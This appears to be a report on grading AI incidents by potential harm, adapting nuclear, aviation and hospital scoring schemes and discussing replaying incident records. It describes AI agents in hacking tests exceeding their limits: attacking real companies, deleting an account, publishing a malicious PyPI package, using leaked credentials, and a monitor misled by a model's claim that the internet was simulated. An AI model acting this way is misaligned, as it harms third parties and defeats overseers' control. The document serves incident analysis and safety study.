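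Bands are easier to defend when data are scarce, but using them still requires checking for shared causes. If the safeguards are independent, the chance of permanent loss is 2.7%, which falls in the 1% to 10% band. If the alarm and the backup share a weakness, the chance rises to 13.5%, in the next band up.

### Giving a range

The $661,500 estimate looks far more exact than it is. The NRC generally gives its results to one significant figure, and a company could do the same by writing "about $0.7 million". The company should also show how much the estimate could vary.

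A small version of the SaferAI method can be done by hand. Suppose the analyst is confident about the token but less sure about the alarm and the backup. For each of them, the analyst gives a 50% chance that the measured failure rate is right, a 25% chance that the true rate is half as high, and a 25% chance that it is twice as high. If the two errors are independent, there are five possible answers:

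| Chance of permanent loss | How likely this answer is |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1 in 16 |
| 1.4% | 4 in 16 |
| 2.7% | 6 in 16 |
| 5.4% | 4 in 16 |
| 10.8% | 1 in 16 |

The true figure therefore has a 14 in 16 chance of lying between 1.4% and 5.4%. Multiplying the two lowest rates together, and then the two highest, would have given a range of 0.7% to 10.8%. That is wider than necessary for most purposes, because both rates are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction.

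The probability-weighted average of the five answers is 3.4%, and the expected harm is about $820,000. Both are higher than the original estimates because doubling a failure rate adds more than halving it removes. An analyst who uses only the most likely value for each branch will therefore tend to underestimate the risk when the possible errors are skewed upward like this.

A range like this covers errors in the tree's numbers but not in its structure. The 13.5% result for a shared weakness lies outside the range. For its more serious or controversial events, the NRC adds a sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. The company should do the same and report the result separately, because averaging it into the range would hide the possibility of a shared weakness, which most needs checking.

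The report could then state the estimate this way: "Given that the agent sent the command with no approval step, the chance of permanent data loss was about 3%, and probably between 1% and 5%. If the alarm and the backup depend on the same storage system, which we have not yet checked, the chance was about 14%."

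## Scoring potential harm when probabilities are missing

The 3% estimate for the failed deletion depended on measured failure rates for the token, the alarm and the backup. Analysts often lack such figures or have to answer the same day. Nuclear regulators, airlines and hospitals have the same problem and use scoring schemes that replace most of the probabilities with a judgement about which protections were left.

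### The nuclear scale counts remaining layers

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency designed it to tell the public how serious a radiation event is. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7 and Three Mile Island Level 5. An event in which radiation kills one person is rated Level 4.

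Most nuclear events harm nobody, so a scale of actual harm would put nearly all of them at zero. For that reason, according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the designers agreed from the start to cover potential consequences too. The manual has several methods for harmless events. The one that carries over most easily to other fields is the "safety layers approach", which covers facilities other than operating reactors:

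1. Identify the worst accident that is physically possible in this type of operation if every relevant safety provision fails, and find its level on the scale.
2. Count the independent safety layers that still stood between the event and that accident.
3. Read the basic rating from the table below.
4. Consider adding one level if the event revealed a common cause that could disable several protections, an inadequate procedure or a poor safety culture.

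| Layers remaining | Worst accident at Levels 5–7 | Worst accident at Levels 3–4 | Worst accident at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A layer should fail only about once in every 100 times it is needed. Two alarms that feed a single interlock count as one layer, and two pumps that share a power supply may also count as one. Monitoring counts only if someone can act on what it detects. An exceptionally reliable barrier, such as a reactor's pressure vessel, can bring the rating down to 0 on its own. The rating can also drop to 0 if the designers expected the problem and all the protections against it were available and worked.

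The fourth step matters when a fault disabled some protections and could have disabled more. In one of the manual's examples, a voltage surge at a power station knocked out two of four backup power units. It could easily have knocked out all four, so the rating rises from Level 1 to Level 2.

On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, a harmless event can't rate above Level 3, because it only made an accident more likely. This cap can understate a very close call. The NRC estimates that the 1975 Browns Ferry fire had a 40% chance of causing core damage. If the result had been a Level 5 accident like Three Mile Island, and each level is ten times as severe as the one below, a 40% chance of it would rate about 4.6.

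The table also gives an event with one remaining layer the same rating as an event with none. If that layer fails once in 100 times, the event with one layer left is about 100 times less likely to end in an accident.

### Aviation asks about the most credible accident

Airlines use a scheme called Event Risk Classification (ERC), which an industry working group named ARMS developed. It asks two questions about an event. If it had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? And how effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that outcome? The answers lead to an index number:

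| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Limited" means that the situation was abnormal but a considerable safety margin remained. "Not effective" means that only luck, or exceptional skill that nobody had trained for, prevented the accident. The assessor ignores barriers that had already failed and counts the one that stopped the event and any behind it. Each answer that involves a possible accident has its own number, so a reader can work back from the index to the judgements that produced it.

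ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), an assessment by the UN's civil aviation agency, finds ERC simple and less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, because it scores events that have already happened and nobody has to guess how often they will occur. Airlines can add up the scores over a year to see whether risk is rising. But judging the barriers remains partly subjective, and an organisation needs a list of its barriers before it starts. Nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and its designers did not intend it for use outside aviation, so an AI company that uses ERC is adapting it without evidence that it works for AI.

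### The European aviation scheme

EU law now has its own version, set out in EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, from the EU's aviation safety agency. It keeps ERC's two questions but gives assessors less freedom in answering them. Severity depends mainly on how many people could have died, which the assessor usually takes from the size of the aircraft. For the barriers, the assessor works through a fixed list of eight, each with a weight:

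| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| Awareness of the situation, and action on it | 2 |
| Warning systems, and action on them | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections, including "providence" | 1 |
| Low energy (for some accident types only) | 1 |

The assessor finds the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to those of any later barriers that remained, ignoring earlier barriers. A total of 1 or 2 gives a barrier score of 1, a total of 3 or 4 gives a score of 2, and so on up to 9. Each extra point on the barrier score divides the numerical risk by ten.

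The Boeing 737 that escaped at Belfast thanks to gentle terrain is large enough to fall in the European scheme's most severe category, X, for more than 100 possible deaths. If providence was the only barrier left, the barrier total is 1 and the result is X1, which is in the red band and has a numerical value of 100,000. X0, worth 1,000,000, is for accidents that happened. ERC would give the Belfast take-off 2,500, its maximum, and has no separate column for actual accidents. The European scheme therefore scores a catastrophic near miss that only luck stopped below an actual accident, but still gives it the highest score available to any near miss.

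More worryingly, a barrier that the assessor only assumes was in place counts as much as one known to have been. The form records the difference, but the score does not reflect it. Suppose that only providence is known to have remained, and the assessor assumes that a warning system would also have worked. If the warning system came after the stopping point, its weight would raise the total from 1 to 4 and cut the numerical risk to a tenth. The order of the list prevents this in the Belfast case, because warnings come before providence. An AI company that wrote its own list might not have this protection, since its alarms and backups often come last and often go untested.

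### Hospitals keep two scores

Some hospital schemes give each event one score for the harm done and another for the harm that was possible. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital network, uses a Safety Assessment Code from 1 to 3:

| Severity | Frequent | Occasional | Uncommon | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Major | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
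| Minor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Staff base the potential score on a reasonable worst case. A score of 3 normally calls for a full root cause investigation, even if the patient was unharmed. The table's columns measure how often such events happen at the hospital, from several times a year to once in several decades. They do not measure how close this event came to causing harm, so a near miss with four sound barriers left can score the same as one with none left.

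Using two scores keeps one from hiding the other. Many hospitals also use an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, which rates medication errors from A to I, mostly by actual outcome. An error that reached a patient and did no harm is rated C, whether it involved a vitamin or a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner. The index is useful for counting injuries but would miss most of what matters about the failed deletion.

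### Scoring the failed deletion

INES covers only radiation, so an AI company first has to decide which AI harms correspond to each INES level. Permanent loss of the customer records would cost the company $20 million, but it would not endanger lives or spread to other organisations. It seems closest to the middle column, which is for accidents at Levels 3 and 4. In that column, the highest rating for an event that caused no harm is 2.

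The rater next counts the layers that remained. The approval step was off. The token check lets a command through on nine days out of ten, so it falls far short of the standard of one failure in 100. The alarm fails 30% of the time and the backup 10%, so neither meets the standard. If their failures are independent, both fail together 3% of the time, and a generous rater might count the pair as one layer. The rating is Level 2 with either one layer or none.

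A rater without the test results might count each named protection as a layer. The alarm and the backup would count as two layers, giving a basic rating of 1. Adding the token check would bring the count to three and the rating to 0.

The rater then considers the additional factors. If someone switched off the approval step without permission, that is the kind of violation the IAEA's manual treats as a sign of poor safety culture, and it could add a level. But the manual reserves the top rating for events in which one more failure would have caused the accident. The count of two therefore stays at Level 1, and the count of three rises from 0 to 1:

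| Layers counted | Basic rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 0 | 1 |

ERC starts from the most credible accident. If the deletion had gone through and caused a loss, the company would most likely have restored the records from backup for $0.5 million. In the event tree, that outcome is nine times as likely as permanent loss, and it costs one-fortieth as much. If permanent loss is this company's "catastrophic" outcome, like the loss of an aircraft, restoring from backup fits best in the "minor" row, which is two rows lower on the matrix and represents losses about 25 times smaller.

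The alarm was the only designed barrier against that outcome. The backup does not count, because restoring from it is part of the outcome. The alarm fails three times in ten, so its effectiveness seems "minimal", which gives an index of 20. Someone who rated it "limited" would get 4.

The failed deletion gets the highest INES rating available to a harmless event of its kind, but less than 1% of ERC's maximum, mainly because INES scoring uses the worst accident the operation could produce, while ERC scoring uses the most credible one. An ERC assessor who chose permanent loss instead would count both the alarm and the backup, and get 102 for "limited" barriers or 502 for "minimal" ones. The INES rating can also rise by a level because of the reason the missing approval step was off, whereas ERC scoring leaves that step out once it has failed.

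The event tree calculation suggests that the low ERC score is misleading here. Permanent loss accounts for most of the expected harm, and the index of 20 leaves it out. A company that uses ERC for AI incidents could score the most credible accident and the credible worst case separately, then act on the higher number. The European scheme partly addresses this problem, since its score is based on the "worst likely" outcome.

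### Severity in AI incident databases

None of the three best-known public collections of AI incidents offers anything comparable. The AI Incident Database stores mostly news reports and relies on separate taxonomies to describe the harm. One taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, can mark an event as a near miss, but it has no grade for how bad the event could have been.

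MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a severity scale to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its charts show how many incidents caused each level of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it works. A language model first summarises each incident and lists the reported harms. It then rates the severity of those harms in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The ratings are based only on the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. This probably makes the ratings of actual harm more consistent, but it could also remove a sentence such as "the token had expired that morning". The failed deletion caused no harm in any category, so the tracker would have no harm to rate.

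The OECD's monitor counts hazards as well as incidents, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), so it recognises potential harm, but only as a category. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, gives the severity only as "AI incident". It does not grade the limited harm the agents did or the much greater harm their access made possible. The OECD's formal definitions already include a "serious AI hazard", so the monitor could grade potential harm without a new concept.

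Ratings of actual harm have problems too, since most incidents can end up in the lowest categories. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents involving automated vehicles. Of these, 33 were rated "negligible", 39 "minor", three "substantial" and none "severe", so 96% were in the bottom two categories.

The ratings don't show that these incidents were mild, because they came from a field for impact on national security, which Abraham and colleagues used as a stand-in for a proper crash scale. A Tesla driver died in 2016 while using Autopilot, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but neither crash was rated severe or "substantial". The three incidents rated "substantial" include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Abraham and colleagues recommend an established injury scale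 such as KABCO, which US police use to grade crashes from property damage to death. That would fix the ratings of actual harm, but a car that missed a pedestrian by a few centimetres would still get the lowest grade.

### How often graders agree

Mylius also checked some of the tracker's ratings by hand. In roughly 20% of incidents, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points, and in a few the gap was much wider. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as harm to democratic norms, than in categories with numbers to count. These were preliminary spot checks of a model against a person, so they do not show how often two people would agree.

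A raw agreement rate can also flatter a scale. If most incidents get the same rating, two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two graders agree 80% of the time. If they used the categories in the same proportions as in the vehicle incidents, chance would produce 47% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.63. If they instead rated 90% of incidents "negligible" and the rest "minor", chance would produce 82% agreement, so their 80% would be slightly worse than chance.

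Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider (2007), in *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, measured agreement between raters using the A-to-I index and found a kappa of 0.61, which researchers usually call substantial. The index classifies errors mostly by what happened to the patient, which should be easier to agree on than what could have happened.

In *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, Dean and Barber (1999) asked 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists to score 50 errors from 0 to 10 for how much harm each could cause, without telling them the outcomes. The average of four judges' scores was reliable, with a coefficient above 0.8, but averages of fewer scores were not reliable enough. By the standard formula for averaging, a single judge's reliability would be a little over 0.5. The average scores also matched the real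 outcomes reasonably well in the 16 cases with known outcomes.

This suggests that people can grade potential harm consistently if several do it independently. But clinicians know what a tenfold overdose does, and few people have comparable experience of AI agents. In aviation, ICAO's assessment of ERC gives no agreement statistics, so its claim that the method is less subjective rests on the scheme's design and expert opinion.

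### Cox's case against risk matrices

ERC and the hospital code are both risk matrices, grids that combine a likelihood category and a severity category into a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) proved that such grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, so the ranking can be wrong even when graders agree perfectly.

A risk matrix can misrank incidents because its cells are rectangles, while risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, where probability times loss is constant. Suppose a company draws one boundary at a 10% probability and puts all losses from $1 million to $10 million in the same severity category. An incident with a 9% chance of a $9 million loss has an expected loss of $810,000. Another with an 11% chance of a $1.1 million loss has an expected loss of $121,000. The second ranks higher because it falls in a higher likelihood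 category and the same severity category, even though the first has an expected loss almost seven times as large. The same can happen at any boundary where the rating changes, so moving the boundary does not solve the problem.

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. In a simple matrix, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided in half. A risk rates "low" if it is in the lower half of both scales and "medium" if it is in the upper half of only one. If the more severe risks are also less likely, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75, every "low" risk has a higher expected harm than every "medium" risk. For example, a risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates "medium" with an expected harm of 0.09, while a risk with 0.375 for each rates "low" with an expected harm of about 0.14.

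Among incidents, small failures happen often and disasters are rare. Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Some designs avoid the worst errors, for example by never letting a top-rated cell share an edge with a bottom-rated one, so a useful matrix needs at least three ratings.

Defenders reply that a matrix is a quick way to decide what needs attention, not a replacement for a calculation. ICAO's guidance describes matrices as a simplistic but practical model that many fields use to see the level of risk and decide whether to act. When there are no probabilities, the realistic alternative may be one manager's unaided opinion, which is harder to check. Cox advised caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, but did not call for a ban.

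The defence is strongest for schemes with wide, even steps. If each category covers a factor of ten, two events in neighbouring cells can be ranked in the wrong order when they differ by up to a factor of ten, which may be tolerable if the events being sorted differ by factors of thousands. The colours of the European aviation scheme are also consistent with its numbers, though the numbers themselves could still be wrong. Every red cell has a value of at least 5,000, every yellow cell is between 50 and 1,000, and no green cell exceeds 10.

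The defence is weaker when people treat scores as measurements. An ERC index of 502 does not mean five times the risk of an index of 101, and a yearly total can rise because one assessor starts choosing "minimal" instead of "limited". The IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety of companies or countries, partly because they differ in how they report minor events.

### Getting more consistent scores

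Much of the disagreement over the failed deletion came from terms without numerical definitions. INES's standard of one failure in 100 settled whether the alarm counted as a layer, but ERC's "minimal" and "limited" allowed a fivefold difference. A company could define "limited" as a 1% to 10% chance that all the remaining barriers fail, and "minimal" as 10% to 50%. These numbers should appear on the scoring form itself. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries interpreted phrases such as "very likely" more closely to how climate scientists intended when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

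Worked examples help with cases the definitions don't settle. The INES manual has dozens, each with the reason for every step, and an AI company could build a similar set from its own incidents. The company should also write its list of barriers before the next incident, so that nobody adds the token check afterward because it happened to work.

Dean and Barber's result suggests having four people score each serious incident separately, ideally without knowing the outcome, and averaging their scores. Averaging works for a 0-to-10 scale but makes less sense for ERC's index, where one score of 2,500 alongside three scores of 20 would largely determine the average. Graders using the index could instead compare their answers to its two questions and discuss any that differ. When their scores are far apart, they have often pictured different accidents, as with the scores of 20 and 502 for the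 failed deletion.

The form should have separate fields for actual harm, the credible worst case and the barriers that remained, and should mark each barrier as tested or assumed. For the failed deletion, the entry could read: "Actual harm: none. Credible worst case: permanent loss of customer records. Remaining barriers: alarm (tested, fails 30% of the time) and backup (tested, fails 10%). Stopped by: expired token, luck." Anyone who later prefers a different scoring scheme can rescore the incident from that entry, which they couldn't do if the company had kept only the score.

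## Re-running the incident

None of the scores for the failed deletion measures what the agent might have done next. It gave up when the database rejected its command, but it might have looked for a new token instead. One version of the event tree assumed a 20% chance of that. Accident investigators usually have to leave such a figure as a guess, because they can't put a pilot back in the cockpit with no memory of the flight and watch what happens.

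An AI developer can come close to re-running an incident. A language model generates text based on the text it is given, which for an agent includes its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. Each next piece of text is usually picked partly at random, so the same starting text can lead to different actions. In a method called resampling, a developer that has kept the record of an incident cuts it off at any chosen point, gives it back to the same model and lets the model continue, hundreds of times if necessary. The share of runs that end differently gives an estimate of how much the real outcome depended on chance.

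### Simulation in automated driving

Developers of automated cars used a similar method years earlier. In 2019 Waymo, a robotaxi company, tested its cars around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained person in the driver's seat who could take over at any time. Some takeovers prevent a collision, so a record of actual collisions could make the software look safer than it was. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of what would have happened if the person had not taken over.

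Schwall and colleagues gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the human driver took over, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds in simulation. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap did not necessarily mean there would have been a collision, because the other road users had been reacting to the human driver. If the simulated car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the recorded car behind might drive straight through it, although its driver would have slowed too. In such cases, they replaced the other road user's recorded behaviour with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash.

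The study covered 6.1 million miles. Very few takeovers had anything to do with safety, so it is unsurprising that more than 99.9% of them led to no contact in simulation. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, which, with 18 actual ones, made a total of 47. None was likely to cause a severe injury. But 13 of the 17 contacts with at least a 10% chance of some injury were simulated, including the most severe, so a list of only the actual contacts would have left out most of the riskiest ones.

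Schwall and colleagues used the software version running at the time of each takeover. Waymo had used these same events to improve its newer software, so any better result from that software could have been misleading. They also gave each simulated road user a single fixed reaction. They acknowledged that this was a simplification, since a distracted driver could turn a simulated near miss into a crash, and suggested giving a probability for each outcome instead.

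Waymo also runs simulations in which a model of a human driver replaces its software. Waymo (2022) simulated an always-attentive, unimpaired driver in reconstructed crashes. Its newer model, the Reference Driver (Waymo, 2026), represents a careful and competent person. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind the newer model.

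A collision in January 2026 shows how much the result of such a simulation depends on where it starts. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, while an attentive human driver, as modeled by the company, would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the human driver's collision would have had more than five times as much energy.

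That comparison seems to begin when the child appears, with the human driver also going 17 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman objected that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route. If the simulation began half a minute earlier, the human driver might do better than the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was therefore under the limit, but it may still have been going too fast.

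### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has used resampling to study real incidents involving AI agents. It disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September, after searching its own test records. In each incident, one of the company's Claude models was trying to retrieve a flag in a hacking test much like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the hacking safeguards on Anthropic's public products.

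1. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the test.
2. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them apparently security scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
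3. An unreleased research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It went looking on the internet, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.
4. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident. It tried to end the test, but the command for doing so didn't work, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

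Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. Anthropic's September assessment added the fourth and used replays to study the other three.

### The model that stopped

The research model was the newest of the three models and the only one that stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, and included it among the reasons for "cautious optimism". It also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

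For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company, and let it take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been a rare and lucky outcome.

The 5.5% figure covers only ten actions, and the model might have stopped later. If each further stretch of ten actions brought a fresh, independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within $n$ stretches would be

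$$P(\text{stops}) = 1 - (1 - 0.055)^n$$

For ten stretches, or 100 actions, that comes to about 43%. Reaching 90% would take about 41 stretches. At the other extreme, if the decisions are fully correlated, a run that doesn't stop in the first ten actions never will, and the chance of stopping within 100 actions is still 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

The answer could also lie in between. Suppose one run in ten has a 55% chance of stopping in each stretch, and the others never stop. Then 5.5% of runs again stop in the first stretch, but the total share that stop levels off at 10%. Longer replays could distinguish these cases. In 200 replays of 100 actions each, about 86 would stop if the stretches were independent, about 20 in the mixed case, and 11 if runs that got past the first stretch never stopped.

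Counterfactual severity depends heavily on whether the stretches are independent or correlated. If they are independent, the attack would probably have ended within a few hundred actions. If they are fully correlated, it would most likely have continued until something external stopped it. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. An analyst who needs a figure now should calculate the harm for both cases and report both.

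### Changing one thing in the record

To find out what the stop depended on, Anthropic edited the research model's record before replaying it. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one. Anthropic also tried writing the first sentence of the model's reasoning. The model backed off every time when Anthropic wrote that the situation was real, and never when it wrote that the internet was simulated.

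The research model therefore stopped reliably once its reasoning plainly stated that the target was real, but it often failed to reach that conclusion. When Anthropic replayed an earlier stage, in which the model had debated whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated 75% of the time.

Inserting a neutral opening sentence also raised the rate of backing off, from 5.5% to 14%. Apparently any inserted text can change the result, so the fairest baseline for the two loaded sentences is the neutral sentence rather than the unedited record.

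Anthropic also gave the research model a way to quit without penalty if the test was broken. In every run, the model used it within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic restarted the model from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs. A working way to quit might have prevented this incident, and perhaps the one in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up.

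Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Anthropic restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package and added technical signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

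Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it could touch became less effective as it kept working. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the record, but in 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model had built up a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it replayed.

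For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and in about 67% when Anthropic inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and didn't change anything. An explicit ban from the operator cut the rate to zero.

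These results measure the effect of one change an analyst can make when re-running an incident. If the test's instructions had ruled out outside systems, the Opus 4.7 attack would probably not have happened. The evidence that a rule at the start would have restrained Mythos 5 is weaker, because a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns and the real run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

### Starting from scratch, and with newer models

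Replays that start partway through can't measure how often a model would get into such a situation, so Anthropic built a simulated hacking test with no legitimate solution and ran models through it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

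The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than the percentages. Another AI system ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often models in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear limits.

Anthropic then gave the newer models the records of the original incidents. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the malicious package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But from the point where the research model had started on its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. From the point where the research model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 held back about 14% of the time and most of the other models never did.

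The replays give some support to the hope raised in July that newer models behave better, but much less than a single model's decision to stop had seemed to give. Each newer model was also continuing from another model's actions, which it might never have taken itself. Most of the replays lasted a single turn, so a model that held back could have gone ahead on the next turn.

Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Eight of its models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did in 38% of runs after Anthropic deliberately trained it on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. OpenAI's model isn't available, so the experiment recreated the situation with different models. The results suggest that such training makes this kind of attack more likely, but they can't show what OpenAI's model would have done with a different incentive.

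### Replaying the safeguards

A developer can also run a safeguard over the record of an incident and see whether it would have reacted. Anthropic did this for the first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block hacking on public products | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Automatic check of each action in Anthropic's coding product | Would probably have prevented the harm | Would probably have stopped it | Would have missed most of it |
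| Monitor that reviews records afterwards | Would have flagged it | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it |
| New monitors that block escapes as they happen | Would have caught it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |

The monitor that reviews records afterwards probably would have missed the most serious incident because it read Mythos 5's reasoning. The model kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged far more when Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

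The same monitor would have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. The flag and the model's decision to stop therefore both depended on the model noticing the harm. An analyst who treated them as independent safeguards would underestimate the risk.

None of these safeguards was running during the tests, so they don't reduce the counterfactual severity of the incidents. They matter for future events, but the results should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic leaves the product filters and the automatic check off during hacking tests because they would interrupt too many of the tests. It built the new monitors, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after it had found the first three incidents, so they may do better on those incidents than on unfamiliar ones. Waymo avoided testing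 its newest software on old takeovers for the same reason.

A replay should also continue after a safeguard blocks an action. In Anthropic's limited tests with the automatic check, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and ran into the check again. Mythos 5 made only simple changes, so Anthropic expected the check to hold, but a more inventive agent might get through.

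### Where replays mislead

No responsible developer would run the agent on the real internet again, so a replay needs a substitute for the systems the agent reached. In its longer replays, Anthropic had a Claude model make up the results of each action. Research on automated driving gives some reason for caution about this kind of simulation. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two AI systems that generate video of what a car will see next, both trained on driving that almost always ended safely. Given scenes from half a second before real crashes, they produced a crash in only 9% and 12% of cases. Often the car slowed by itself, or the other vehicle vanished. A system also trained on accident footage produced the crash in 86% of cases, though it had more false alarms on similar but uneventful footage (8% against 2%).

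A language model that simulates computer systems might have a similar bias. For example, it might return an error message where the real system would have let the agent in. The driving result doesn't show that this happens, but a developer can check by giving the simulator the first half of some recorded attacks and counting how many succeed.

Even an unbiased simulator can leave out what made an incident distinctive. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give the example of a car that emerges from a side street just after the simulation starts. Nothing in the earlier recording indicates that car, so a simulator given only that recording produces a plausible drive instead of the one that took place. Zhang and colleagues got closer to the right answer by also giving the simulator the later recording. They tested this only over short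 periods, in which other drivers had no time to react.

The security scanner that leaked its credentials in the Mythos 5 incident corresponds to the emerging car. A simulator without information about the scanner would rarely generate one, so the replays would rarely reach the company's database. Investigators who want to know how this incident could have gone should include in the simulation what they later learned about the systems involved. If they only want to know how such a model tends to behave, plausible stand-ins for those systems are enough.

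The record also still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may make the model more likely to misbehave again. An estimate of how much worse this event could have been should keep those earlier actions because they happened, just as the NRC keeps a failed pump in its calculation. To estimate how often such events begin, however, the re-run has to start from a record without any misbehaviour.

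AI graders decided whether each replay counted as backing off, because there were too many for people to read. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, such as the 5.5% rate of backing off. Small grading errors can greatly distort a rate that low. If the grader wrongly counted 3% of the continued attacks as backing off and made no other mistakes, the true rate would be about 2.6%.

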